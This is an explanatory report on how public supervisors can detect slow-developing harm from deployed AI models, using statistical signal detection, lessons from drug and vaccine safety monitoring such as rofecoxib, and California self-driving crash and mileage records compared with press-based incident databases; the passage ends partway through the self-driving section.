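# What supervisors need to know about a deployed AI model to detect slow-developing harm

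## Slow-onset harm, supervisors and the records they can ask for

Companies and public agencies use AI models to steer cars, rank patients, check benefit claims and answer questions from the public. Some of the harm these models do is obvious. If a car drives itself into a pedestrian, investigators know who was hurt, when and where, and can start work that day. Other harm looks like ordinary bad luck, as it sometimes does in medicine. For every 10,000 women who took a combined hormone treatment after the menopause, there were about 37 heart attacks a year, compared with about 30 among similar women on a dummy pill. A doctor with a hundred such patients would see one extra heart attack in fourteen years and couldn't tell which one it was. Detecting the difference took a large trial that followed women for about five years on average.

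Slow-onset harm accumulates across many people or over a long time, so no single event reveals it. An AI model can cause it by making the same small error very often, for instance by slightly underestimating how ill one group of patients is. Supervisors are responsible for noticing this harm. A supervisor is a public body outside the company or agency using a model, with power to demand information or order changes. The provider builds or sells the model, and the deployer uses it on people or cases. A software firm that sells a hospital a model for spotting infections is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when people use ChatGPT directly.

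The telemetry from a model in use consists of inputs, outputs, human decisions, complaints and later outcomes. Supervisors can ask for four kinds of record drawn from it. Outcomes by group show how results, errors or later events differ between, say, men and women or young and old. A drift metric measures how far current inputs, outputs or accuracy have moved from an earlier reference period. An override rate is the share of model outputs that a person changes or rejects. An incident log describes individual harmful or potentially harmful events.

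### Counting against an expectation

Any single case of a slow harm could have happened anyway, so a supervisor can detect the harm only by comparing the number of cases with the number expected from the base rate, which is how often the harmful event happens without the model. When the event is rare and the product multiplies the risk, a few cases are enough. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recounts how voluntary reports about Rotashield, an American vaccine for infants, pointed to a bowel obstruction within a year of its launch. Later studies estimated that the risk 3 to 14 days after vaccination was more than 20 times that of unvaccinated infants. Heart attacks, by contrast, are common, and the painkiller rofecoxib stayed on the US market until 2004, although some researchers argue that its heart risks were visible up to four years earlier.

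The base rate also has to be for the right event. During the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns, the European Medicines Agency required manufacturers to compare reported illnesses with expected numbers, at first every month. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of vaccine makers, describes a request to include sepsis in a search for a rare inflammatory syndrome. The syndrome affects roughly 0.5 to 2 children per 100,000 a year after infection, while sepsis affects 300 to 600 adults per 100,000, so the resulting ratio was impossible to interpret.

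A supervisor also needs a denominator, which is a measure of use such as miles, patients, decisions or conversations, to work out the rate of harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of AI incidents depends on how readily people report, how much people use the systems, and how often each use does harm. They searched a public incident database for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm, because some entries summarised many cases. One drew on an OpenAI statement about its own users. Without the number of relevant conversations in each year, a supervisor cannot tell from the entries or the cases whether chatbots became more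 dangerous or only more widely used, and companies mostly do not publish that number.

### How many events it takes

Suppose a supervisor would expect E injuries among the people a model covers if the model did no harm. Chance alone moves such a count up or down by about √E. To keep false alarms to 5%, the supervisor raises the alarm only when the count passes E + 1.645√E. Now suppose the model multiplies the risk by r. The count will centre on rE, with a spread of √(rE), and it will pass the alarm line four times in five if rE − 0.84√(rE) reaches that line. Solving for E gives

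E = ((1.645 + 0.84 × √r) / (r − 1))²

This is roughly how many baseline events are needed for an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a relative rise of r with a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for increases.

For a 20% rise, r is 1.2 and the answer is about 165 expected events. The alarm line is then at about 186, and a harmful model would produce 198 injuries on average. For a doubling, the answer is about 8, though the approximation is rough for such small numbers. The exact tables in *Design Considerations*, a chapter on study design from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, give about 9.

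At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, a supervisor therefore needs about 165,000 person-years to detect the 20% rise and 8,000 to detect the doubling. (One person followed for one year is one person-year.) A deployer with 50,000 patients would take more than three years to accumulate 165,000 person-years. A supervisor who pools the records of ten such deployers would take four months, which is a good reason for someone outside any single hospital or company to do the counting. These figures assume that the base rate is already known. If the supervisor has to measure it in a comparison group of equal size, IARC estimates that the study must follow roughly four times as many people.

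It also assumes that every injury reaches the supervisor, and with voluntary reporting most do not. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review, found that a median of 94% of drug reactions go unreported. Severe reactions can go unreported too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, of which about 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme.

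If people report one event in twenty, the supervisor still needs 165 expected reports to detect a 20% rise, but those now correspond to 3,300 events over 3.3 million person-years. Detecting a doubling takes 160,000 person-years instead of 8,000. By the time the supervisor could detect the 20% rise, the model would have injured about 660 extra people, compared with 33 under full reporting.

The share of events that people report also changes. If it goes from 5% to 6%, reports rise by a fifth with no change in harm. Serradell and colleagues suspect that constant news coverage pushed up reporting of reactions to COVID-19 vaccines. Better record-keeping can mislead in the same way. Davis worked on the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links the vaccinations and diagnoses of millions of members of US health plans. In an early trial of its methods, an old whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer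 seizures than its safer replacement. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures, and the old vaccine showed the higher risk, as expected, only after the researchers corrected for that trend.

The latest quarter tends to look safer than it was, because a deployer can count its patients immediately, but an injury may take months to appear and even longer to be recorded.

Lowering the alarm threshold would cause more false alarms, which take up investigators' time and can lead people to give up something useful. If a supervisor runs a 5% test on twenty patient groups, one group on average will set off the alarm even when the model harms nobody. The same test run monthly on fresh data has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. A 1% test produces fewer false alarms, but detecting a 20% rise then requires about 263 expected events instead of 165. Yih, Fireman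 and colleagues (2011) found that some causes of false signals in the Datalink were preventable and that others are unavoidable in any system of this type. A signal is therefore a departure from what was expected that is large enough to justify an investigation, but it does not prove cause.

A supervisor who tests only for a large rise in harm can also miss a smaller one. The Datalink's early method compared "no extra risk" with one alternative that the researchers chose in advance. Davis explains that if the true rise is 20% and the chosen alternative is a doubling, the data fit "no extra risk" better, and the system gives the all-clear. The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved the problem with a method that estimates the rise from the data and tests for any risk above normal.

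Harm that falls mainly on one group is easier to find, provided the supervisor knows the make-up of the whole user population. A person refused a loan cannot tell whether the refusal is part of a pattern. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each group's share of harm reports with its share of all users. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and the group files at most b times as many reports per harmful event as the average, its true risk is at least β/b times the average. For example, a group whose share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users, and which over-reports by no more than 25%, faces at least 1.4 times the average risk.

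On vaccine and mortgage data, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data behind the original discoveries. Its weakness is that nobody can calculate b from the reports alone. The method also cannot detect a model that harms every group equally, because each group's share of the reports then stays the same.

### Reporting theatre

A company can send a supervisor many figures that don't help detect slow-developing harm. Reporting counts as "reporting theatre" if its figures would look much the same whether or not harm was occurring, if they would change too late to be useful, or if nobody is obliged to act on them.

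A model can misjudge patients all year without going offline, so its monthly minutes of downtime would not reveal this slow-onset harm, though a supervisor may want that figure for other reasons. A count of voluntary injury reports might rise, but in the example above it would do so only after about 660 extra injuries.

Even when a figure changes early enough to warn of harm, nobody may follow it up. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* looked for later research on 56 suspected drug reactions that researchers had found in databases of voluntary reports and published. It found no study confirming any of them, and most had received no rigorous follow-up. A legal duty to report does not solve this problem. Some AI providers in the EU must now report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues find no mandate to combine those reports, and a slow harm would show up in the combined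 reports.

### What practitioners lack, and who holds the data

People who monitor AI systems for a living describe many of the same difficulties. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected their views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the results in March as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). The team held three workshops in 2025, reviewed 87 papers and sorted monitoring into six categories.

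| Category | Question | What practitioners lack or find hard |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Baselines and alarm thresholds; correct answers to check outputs against; detecting drift; the cost of long-term tracking |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines; costs beyond computing |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Knowledge of who the users are and how they behave; good use of telemetry; collecting feedback |
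| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to regulations and directives? | Tracking breaches of terms of service; keeping up with changing policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Measures of benefit; incident logs that capture large-scale effects; tracing the effects of models that anyone can download |

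Slow-onset harm mostly falls under functionality, human factors and large-scale impacts. Without a baseline, a supervisor has no base rate, and without information about the users, a supervisor cannot compare groups. Rao and colleagues repeat a question from earlier research about how an incident log can capture harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and one said it was unclear what the plan is once somebody detects an anomaly. These are opinions from people in the field. Rao and colleagues do not measure how common each problem is or test a remedy, and they leave out monitoring of society at large, such as economic trends, where some slow harms would appear.

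Some of the missing data already exists inside companies. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, proposed a scheme with three classes of information about models in use:

- Model integration and usage: which applications and industries use a model, and how much. Model hosts, the firms that run the model on their servers, usually hold this.
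- Application usage: what people do with a particular application. Application developers usually hold this.
- Impact and incidents: what happens to people and society. This usually comes from outside observation, such as surveys, economic statistics and incident reports.

A supervisor needs data from the impact class to count harms and from the two usage classes to turn that count into a rate. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to link the usage and impact data. They list data that governments could start requesting, including total volume of use, volume by industry, the purpose of requests (therapy or CV screening, for example), chat logs from consenting users, and counts of declined requests and closed accounts.

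They acknowledge several drawbacks. Volume figures are coarse, and a breakdown by industry may reveal commercial secrets. Users who agree to share their chats may not be typical. A company that has to report misuse gains a reason to detect less of it, so a falling count could mean that the product is safer or that the company is looking less carefully. If people run a downloaded model on their own computers, no central host has the usage data.

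The scheme is a proposal for general-purpose language models, and the information it would have companies provide covers use much better than later outcomes. Hospitals and public agencies usually record outcomes such as a hospital admission or a lost benefit, and they keep those records for their own purposes. To use the records as evidence about a model, someone has to link them to records of who was exposed to it, which produces linked outcome data.

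## Rofecoxib: injury reports compared with health records

Medicine is a good place to test linked outcome data because doctors and pharmacies already record who took which drug and when. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, relieved arthritis and was easier on the stomach than older drugs, but it also caused heart attacks. Many patients were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one had no particular reason to suspect the drug. Researchers have since used the injury reports and health records from those years to work out when a regulator could have detected the risk from each source.

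### From launch to withdrawal

Regulators in the United States and Europe approved rofecoxib in 1999. In June 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the results of VIGOR, a trial that Merck had run to find out whether rofecoxib harmed the stomach less than naproxen, an older drug. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of the class of painkillers that includes rofecoxib, reports that 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took one of the two drugs. Serious damage to the stomach and gut was about half as common with rofecoxib, but about 0.5% of the people taking it had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* gives figures of 1.1% and 0.5% for heart attacks, strokes and deaths combined.

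The trial had no placebo group, so its results could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The investigators suggested that naproxen was protective. To account for the whole difference between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The FDA added a warning about heart attacks and strokes to rofecoxib's label in April 2002, but the drug stayed on sale.

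A second trial, APPROVe, tested rofecoxib against a placebo in about 2,600 people with a history of bowel growths. Of those on rofecoxib, 3.5% had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of those on the placebo. The difference appeared after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. KFF Health News' *Recall of Merck Arthritis Drug Vioxx Recall Leads to New Questions* reported that about two million people were taking it at the time.

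Health records could have helped settle the argument about VIGOR in 2000 or 2001. A researcher with access to them could have compared rofecoxib users with people who took neither rofecoxib nor naproxen, and naproxen could not have explained a difference between the groups.

### How regulators screen injury reports

A spontaneous report is one that someone chooses to file because they suspect that a product caused an injury. Regulators collect these reports in large databases, which contain no count of the people who took each drug without incident. To get round the missing denominator, they compare drugs with each other. For each pair of a drug and an injury, they sort all the reports into a two-by-two table, here with invented numbers:

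| | Reports of heart attack | Reports of other injuries |
|---|---|---|
| New painkiller | a = 20 | b = 980 |
| All other drugs | c = 4,000 | d = 96,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the injury's share of the drug's own reports, divided by its share of the reports on all other drugs:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

A common rule is to investigate a pair once it has at least three reports and a ratio of at least 2. In the example, heart attacks make up 2% of the new painkiller's reports and 4% of the reports on other drugs, so the ratio is 0.5 and nobody investigates the pair.

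The painkiller could still have doubled its users' risk of a heart attack. The ratio depends on what people report, and doctors who see many heart attacks in older patients rarely blame a painkiller. They are quicker to report a rash or a bleeding stomach, and each of those reports makes heart attacks a smaller share of the drug's reports. If another 1,000 people reported rashes, the ratio would fall to 0.25 without any change in the number of heart attacks. For the ratio to reach 2, the drug would need 86 heart attack reports alongside the original 980 others.

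Small numbers cause the opposite problem. If a regulator would expect 0.01 reports of a drug and an injury together by chance and one arrives, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 100. Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls each ratio towards what is typical of the whole database, most strongly where there are few reports. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way for de-risking* (Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues, 2017) describes a widely used shrinkage measure, EB05, which is the lower end of a range that probably contains the true ratio. If EB05 is 2, one can be 95% confident that people report the pair at least twice as often as they would if the drug and the injury were unrelated. EB05 stops a single odd report from raising an alarm, but it can't make up for heart attacks that nobody reported.

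### Reports that came after the drug had gone

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, applied EB05 to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection of reports from more than 100 countries. They found no report of a heart attack on rofecoxib before the last quarter of 2003. EB05 passed their threshold of 2 only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. It rose to 48.3 in 2006 and 48.5 in 2008.

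VigiBase received 2,422 reports of heart attacks on rofecoxib. About 93% of those heart attacks happened before the withdrawal, as expected, since people then stopped taking the drug, but some were reported years later. New reports jumped in the third quarter of 2006 and again in the second quarter of 2008, roughly two and four years after the withdrawal. Patadia and colleagues attribute the increase to publicity. They also wonder whether lawyers encouraged patients and doctors to report old heart attacks, though they have no data on this.

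Lawyers filed about 3% of all reports in the FDA's database, which Maciejewski and colleagues studied. After VIGOR appeared in a medical journal in November 2000, doctors' reports on rofecoxib held steady while lawyers' reports grew substantially. The FDA began to record who had filed each report only in 2002, so the trend before then is uncertain. For celecoxib, a similar painkiller, a burst of reports around 2004 came largely from lawyers and people who did not identify themselves. A supervisor who sees a rising count therefore has to ask who is reporting and what prompted them. The same applies to databases that collect AI incidents from the press.

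The VigiBase result probably makes reports look slower than they were. Patadia and colleagues list "acute myocardial infarction" and "silent myocardial infarction" among their search terms, but not plain "myocardial infarction", the usual medical name for a heart attack. In the FDA's database, heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of the rofecoxib reports from 1999 onwards. The French national database held enough reports of blood clots in arteries for a statistical signal by the end of 2001, and the Australian database held enough reports of heart attacks for one by the end of 2002.

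However, the Australian signal was based on six reports, and a suspicion with so few behind it is easy to dismiss. The country's drug safety committee issued its first alert in October 2003, but pharmacies dispensed increasing amounts of rofecoxib until late 2004.

### Following patients through their health records

Patadia and colleagues also searched seven European health databases, which covered about 30 million people and linked each person's prescriptions to later diagnoses. Doctors recorded the diagnoses during ordinary care, so a heart attack appeared in the data whether or not anyone suspected rofecoxib. For each quarter, the researchers compared the rate of heart attacks among people taking the drug with the rate among people not taking it. They counted a ratio of 2 or more as a signal.

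In the third quarter of 2000, the ratio was 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.84 to 6.72. By the end of that year, the databases had recorded 49 heart attacks over about 5,600 person-years of rofecoxib use. The ratio was then 4.8, which implies about ten of the 49 would have happened anyway. That is close to the eight or nine expected events a supervisor needs to detect a doubling of risk. The ratio fell to between 3 and 4 in 2001 and eventually to about 2.

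The drug may not have caused all of the early excess. The method did not correct for confounding, meaning differences between users and non-users that themselves affect the outcome. People with painful arthritis may already have weaker hearts, and doctors may have given the new drug to their frailest patients first.

In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem by comparing people who were more alike. From the records of British family doctors, they counted first heart attacks, strokes and cases of heart failure among people prescribed rofecoxib at least once, then analysed these events in two ways.

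A nested case-control study compares people who had the event (the cases) with similar people from the same population who had not (the controls). Moslemzadeh and colleagues matched 3,218 cases with 10,745 controls of the same age and sex, at the same medical practice and at the same time. About 42% of the cases had been prescribed rofecoxib in the previous three months, compared with 37% of the controls. After adjustment for smoking, weight, other illnesses and other drugs, current users had 1.18 times the risk of people who had stopped more than six months earlier (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.29). The controls had also taken rofecoxib at some point, so they too had the kind of pain for which doctors prescribe it.

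A case-crossover study compares each case with the same person's past instead of with controls. The researchers looked at the three months before the event and at up to four earlier three-month periods, with a gap of three months in between. If rofecoxib causes heart attacks, people should be more likely to be taking it just before the event than at other times. They were taking it in 42% of the periods just before an event and in 29% of the earlier ones, and the resulting ratio was 1.83 (1.53 to 2.18). A person's sex, genes and long-standing habits are the same in every period, so they can't explain the difference.

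In this design, a drug's growing popularity looks like harm. If 29% of patients used a harmless drug in one period and 42% in a later one, the comparison would give a ratio of about 1.8. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that rising use inflates their estimate, and that the fall in use after the 2002 label change may have lowered it. One remedy is to measure the trend in use among people who did not have the event and adjust for it. The researchers cite a Danish study that did this and found a signal for heart attacks after a year and a half, compared with three and a half years for an ordinary comparison of users and non-users.

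To see how early a warning could have come, the team repeated both analyses on the data from the first year after the UK launch, then the first two years, and so on. The case-crossover design gave a signal after two years, in May 2001, and the nested case-control design after three. The nested case-control estimate was almost the same a year earlier (1.48, compared with 1.46 at three years), but there were too few events to rule out chance.

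### Watching the total number of heart attacks

All these methods require a record of who took the drug. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) examined whether a regulator could have detected the harm without such a record, from the number of heart attack patients two Boston hospitals admitted each month.

They used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool that factories use to notice when a machine is slipping out of adjustment. The chart keeps a running total S, which changes each month as follows:

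new S = old S + z − k, or 0 if that is negative

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the month's rate exceeds the baseline average, and k is an allowance that stops trivial excesses from adding up. Suppose k is 1 and the alarm line is at 1.18. A month at 1.5 standard deviations above average adds 0.5 to the total, so one such month raises no alarm, but three in a row bring the total to 1.5 and trigger it. The chart can therefore detect a small but persistent rise, the pattern a slow-onset harm would produce.

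Brownstein and colleagues used 1997 and 1998 as their baseline, when heart attack admissions averaged 47.1 a month per 100,000 people served, with a standard deviation of 2.8. They set the alarm threshold at 1.18 so that false alarms would occur every 50 months on average. The first alarm came in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib went on sale, when the rate was 51.5. A second began in November 2000 and lasted until October 2004.

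The January alarm is weak evidence, because a chart that averages one false alarm every 50 months has roughly a 23% chance of producing at least one in the 13 months from January 1999 to January 2000. Chance is a much less likely explanation for an alarm that lasts four years. Busier hospitals don't explain it, because admissions for appendicitis, for pneumonia and influenza, and for a swollen main artery did not follow the same pattern.

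The size of the rise is harder to believe. While rofecoxib was on the market, heart attack admissions were 18.5% higher than in the other months, or 14% higher after adjustment for season, long-term trend and total admissions. American pharmacies filled about 25 million rofecoxib prescriptions in 2001, the peak year. If each lasted a month, about 2.1 million people were taking the drug at any one time, or 0.7% of the population. They were older than average, so without the drug they might have had four times their share of heart attacks, or 3% of the national total. In that case, doubling their risk would have raised the national total by 3%. The drug would have had to multiply their risk by about seven to produce a rise of 18.5%.

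If we include celecoxib, which was also on sale, and assume that it was equally harmful, the expected rise is still only about 6%. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that rofecoxib caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States over its whole time on the market. Nearly a million Americans a year went into hospital with a heart attack, so this estimate is also equivalent to a small rise, of 2% or 3%. Boston's doctors may have prescribed more rofecoxib than doctors elsewhere, but they are unlikely to have prescribed several times more.

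Other factors probably contributed to the rise. In September 2000, American and European cardiology societies changed the definition of a heart attack to rely on a more sensitive blood test, which would have led hospitals to diagnose milder cases. The sustained alarm began two months later. The rate was also rising before either painkiller went on sale, from 48.8 patients per 10,000 in 1997 to 51.0 in 1998.

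The alarm ended one month after the withdrawal, but this is weaker evidence against rofecoxib than it looks, because the rate must have started to fall well before Merck acted. The running total had peaked at 16.5 in March 2003, and a total that high could not fall far enough in one month to end the alarm. The yearly figures confirm the earlier fall. The rate was 61.1 patients per 10,000 in 2003, 52.6 in 2004 and 48.8 in 2005. If it had stayed at its 2003 level until the withdrawal and then dropped at once to its 2005 level, the 2004 figure would have been about 58, not 52.6. Yet until the withdrawal, rofecoxib was still selling at more than 90% of the previous year's pace.

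A supervisor can therefore use a CUSUM chart to detect a change, but needs other data to find the cause. This matters for AI because a hospital may switch on a model for all its patients on the same day. The hospital then has no unexposed patients to compare with the exposed ones, and no patients who go on and off the model as people go on and off a painkiller. Hospitals that do not use the model, or that adopt it later, could provide the comparison.

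### How much the early dates prove

The methods differ in how large a risk they found as well as in when they found it.

| Data | Method | First signal | Estimate at that point | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston admissions (Brownstein and colleagues) | CUSUM chart | January 2000 | 9% above baseline | 18.5% above months without rofecoxib |
| European health records (Patadia and colleagues) | Users compared with non-users | Third quarter of 2000 | 4.5 times the risk | About 2 times |
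| UK doctors' records (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | Case-crossover | May 2001 | 3.94 times | 1.83 times |
| UK doctors' records (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | Nested case-control | May 2002 | 1.46 times | 1.18 times |
| WHO injury reports (Patadia and colleagues) | EB05 | Fourth quarter of 2004 | EB05 of 2.94 | EB05 of 48.5 at its peak |

The estimates vary partly because the researchers counted different outcomes and compared different groups. The UK study included heart failure, which family doctors record less reliably than heart attacks, and its nested design compared current users with past users. But in all three analyses that followed individual patients, the estimate also shrank as more data came in. Early signals can be expected to shrink, because when data are scarce, an estimate is more likely to cross the alarm threshold if chance has pushed it up, which makes a first signal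 a poor guide to how many people the product has hurt.

The researchers also knew, with hindsight, which drug and which injury to look for, whereas a regulator in 2000 had to watch thousands of combinations, some of which would have set off alarms by chance. This matters less for rofecoxib than for most drugs, because from June 2000 the VIGOR results gave regulators a specific reason to check for heart attacks among its users. Patadia and colleagues also estimate that getting access to the records could have taken another six months to a year, which would move their signal from 2000 to 2001.

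Even so, the case for linked records does not depend on the exact quarter. By 2001 or 2002, several sets of records could have provided evidence against the theory that naproxen was protective, without doctors having to suspect anything. Regulators might still not have acted on it, since they already had a large randomised trial that pointed in the same direction.

### A rare injury that reports caught quickly

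Spontaneous reports work much better when the injury is rare and strange. Suppose that in the invented database above, only 10 of the 100,000 reports on other drugs concern an unusual clotting disorder. If six of a new vaccine's 1,000 reports concerned this disorder, its PRR would be 60. If those six reports concerned heart attacks instead, the PRR would be 0.15.

Similarly, on 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, about six weeks after Americans began to receive it. They had reports of six women who had both clots in the veins that drain the brain and a low level of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. About 6.8 million people had received the vaccine. When the agencies lifted the pause ten days later, they knew of 15 cases among about 8 million doses.

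Doctors recognised the disorder because clots and low platelets seldom occur together. They were also watching for it because European regulators had just linked AstraZeneca's vaccine to a similar disorder. Publicity helped here because it reached doctors while people were still being vaccinated, whereas the many rofecoxib reports it prompted came too late to help. The agencies also knew the number of doses, so they could calculate a rate from the reports.

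Linked health records might well have missed it. At the rate known on the day of the pause, records covering a tenth of the people vaccinated would have included, on average, less than one case.

Many harms that AI models could cause in hospitals look more like heart attacks than like this disorder. Voluntary reports about an AI medical device depend on doctors suspecting the software, just as reports about rofecoxib depended on them suspecting the tablets.

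### Searching health records as a matter of routine

The FDA has a standing system, Sentinel, for the kind of search that researchers later carried out for rofecoxib. The agency created it in 2008, and by 2016, according to Patadia and colleagues, its database held medical and pharmacy data on 178 million health plan members. Participating insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format. The FDA sends them a program, they run it on their data, and they send back summary results, so patients' detailed records can stay where they are.

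Most of this work tests a particular suspicion, for example by comparing strokes among users of one drug and users of an alternative. The FDA can also scan many diagnoses at once for an unexpected excess. Under American law, the agency can order a manufacturer to run a new safety study only if it finds that injury reports and this system would not be enough to answer the question. The European Medicines Agency began building a similar network, DARWIN EU, in 2022.

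Sentinel can do this because a pharmacy's bill shows which drug a person received and when. An insurance claim does not normally show whether a model ranked the patient, which version the hospital was using or what score the patient received. To search for harm from AI in the same way, a supervisor would first have to require deployers to record those details for each patient, in a form that someone can link to later diagnoses.

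## Self-driving cars in California: crash reports, miles driven and incident databases

Self-driving cars log when the software was driving and how far it went, so the companies that run them have the exposure records that hospitals using AI often lack. Although each crash is sudden, a change in the crash rate can be a slow-onset harm. If a software update raises the rate from 10 to 12 crashes per million miles, nobody can tell which crashes are the extra ones. California has collected crash reports and mileage from companies testing these cars, and journalists have covered the same companies closely. Researchers can therefore compare official records with databases built from press reports, which are often the only public source on other AI harms.

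### Official records and press databases

Until April 2026, a company testing self-driving cars on public roads had ten days to tell California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about any collision that damaged property or injured or killed someone. By 1 January each year, it also had to report how many miles each car had driven itself each month up to the end of November. The last draft of the replacement rules reproduces the old wording (California DMV, 2026).

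Only testing permits carried these duties, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies with a deployment permit, which allows a commercial service, kept sending crash reports anyway, but the yearly mileage reports covered only test driving. Companies logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, so the yearly reports probably missed most of the driving in that period.

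The AI Incident Database is a crowdsourced collection of harmful events involving AI. By October 2025 it contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, mostly from the press. The OECD runs a similar AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which also counts potential dangers. Both group news stories by event, though Mengesha and colleagues note that they find and edit their material differently.

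Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well the AI Incident Database reflects California's collision records. They found 75 incidents involving self-driving cars in the database between July 2014 and February 2025, with 565 reports. The database had no incidents in 57% of those months. The mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. A few very late reports account for much of that, since the curve the researchers fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days. A supervisor relying on the database still could not assume that the latest half-year was complete.

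### How closely the two records agree

The researchers wanted to know whether press data could show what stage a risk had reached. They defined six phases, running from no recorded incidents, through rapid expansion, to a risk that is rare and under control. Simple rules assign each month to a phase according to how far its count is from the average and whether the recent trend is upwards. They applied the rules separately to the press incidents and the official collisions, then compared the results over 85 shared months. (They give the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, and do not explain the difference.)

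| Statistic | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Whether two counts rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (exactly together) | 0.123 |
| Best correlation after a time shift | The same, after moving one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting | 0.199, at two months; not statistically significant |
| Phase agreement | The share of months that both records place in the same phase | 15.3%, against 9.7% expected by chance |
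| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible | 0.062 |
| Change points | Dates on which the average level of a series shifts | The press data matched two of the five official dates |

Kappa is calculated from the two percentages above it: (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Abraham and colleagues conclude that their statistical method cannot recover the phases in the official record from the press data alone.

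That conclusion is right, but part of the disagreement arises because the DMV reports and the press database count different things. California's rule covered any collision that damaged property, and the monthly total reached 22. The press database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, because minor collisions don't usually make the news. The Assembly's paper cites research that 58% of the crashes companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Of the more than 2,000 crashes that companies have reported nationally since 2021, only 218 involved injuries, and seven of those were serious. The press database might track serious crashes fairly well and still have almost no correlation with the total.

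The press series also appears to include crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas, whose human drivers were supposed to be supervising. Neither kind of crash belongs in a comparison with California's records of self-driving tests.

Small monthly counts would weaken the correlation between collisions and press reports even if the press chose which collisions to cover at random. If California recorded an average of 10 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and the press covered a random 6% of them, the correlation between the two monthly counts would be only about 0.37. Chance also makes the estimate imprecise. With 85 months of data, a measured correlation of 0.123 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.33.

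The phase comparison has a similar problem. The press database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could never match. The records matched in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. This agreement is a little better than the overall kappa indicates, but still poor.

The two matching change points are weak evidence that the press and official series agree. Every change point in both series falls at a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the software considered only every fifth month. With so few possible dates, three press change points placed at random would match at least two of the five official ones about a quarter of the time. Abraham and colleagues link the official shifts that the press data missed to the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise,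 General Motors' robotaxi company. Those events changed how much companies drove but did not necessarily change the danger per mile.

A stronger objection to using press data for rates is that it contains too few incidents. The database gained about 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, so at that pace a supervisor would wait more than 23 years for the 165 expected events needed to detect a 20% rise, even if the number of miles never changed. According to the California Assembly, companies reported 927 crashes to the federal regulator in the year before June 2026. At that rate, 165 crashes would take just over two months.

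Most of those 927 crashes were probably minor, but minor crashes can reveal a fault before it kills someone. After several rear-end collisions, the federal regulator investigated complaints that Cruise's cars braked too hard. It closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise had recalled the software to correct the fault.

### Dividing by miles

Abraham and colleagues divided the number of incidents reported in the press by the miles that companies reported to the DMV for December 2020 to November 2024. Over those four years, the number of incidents was almost flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 in total. They take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflected more driving rather than greater danger.

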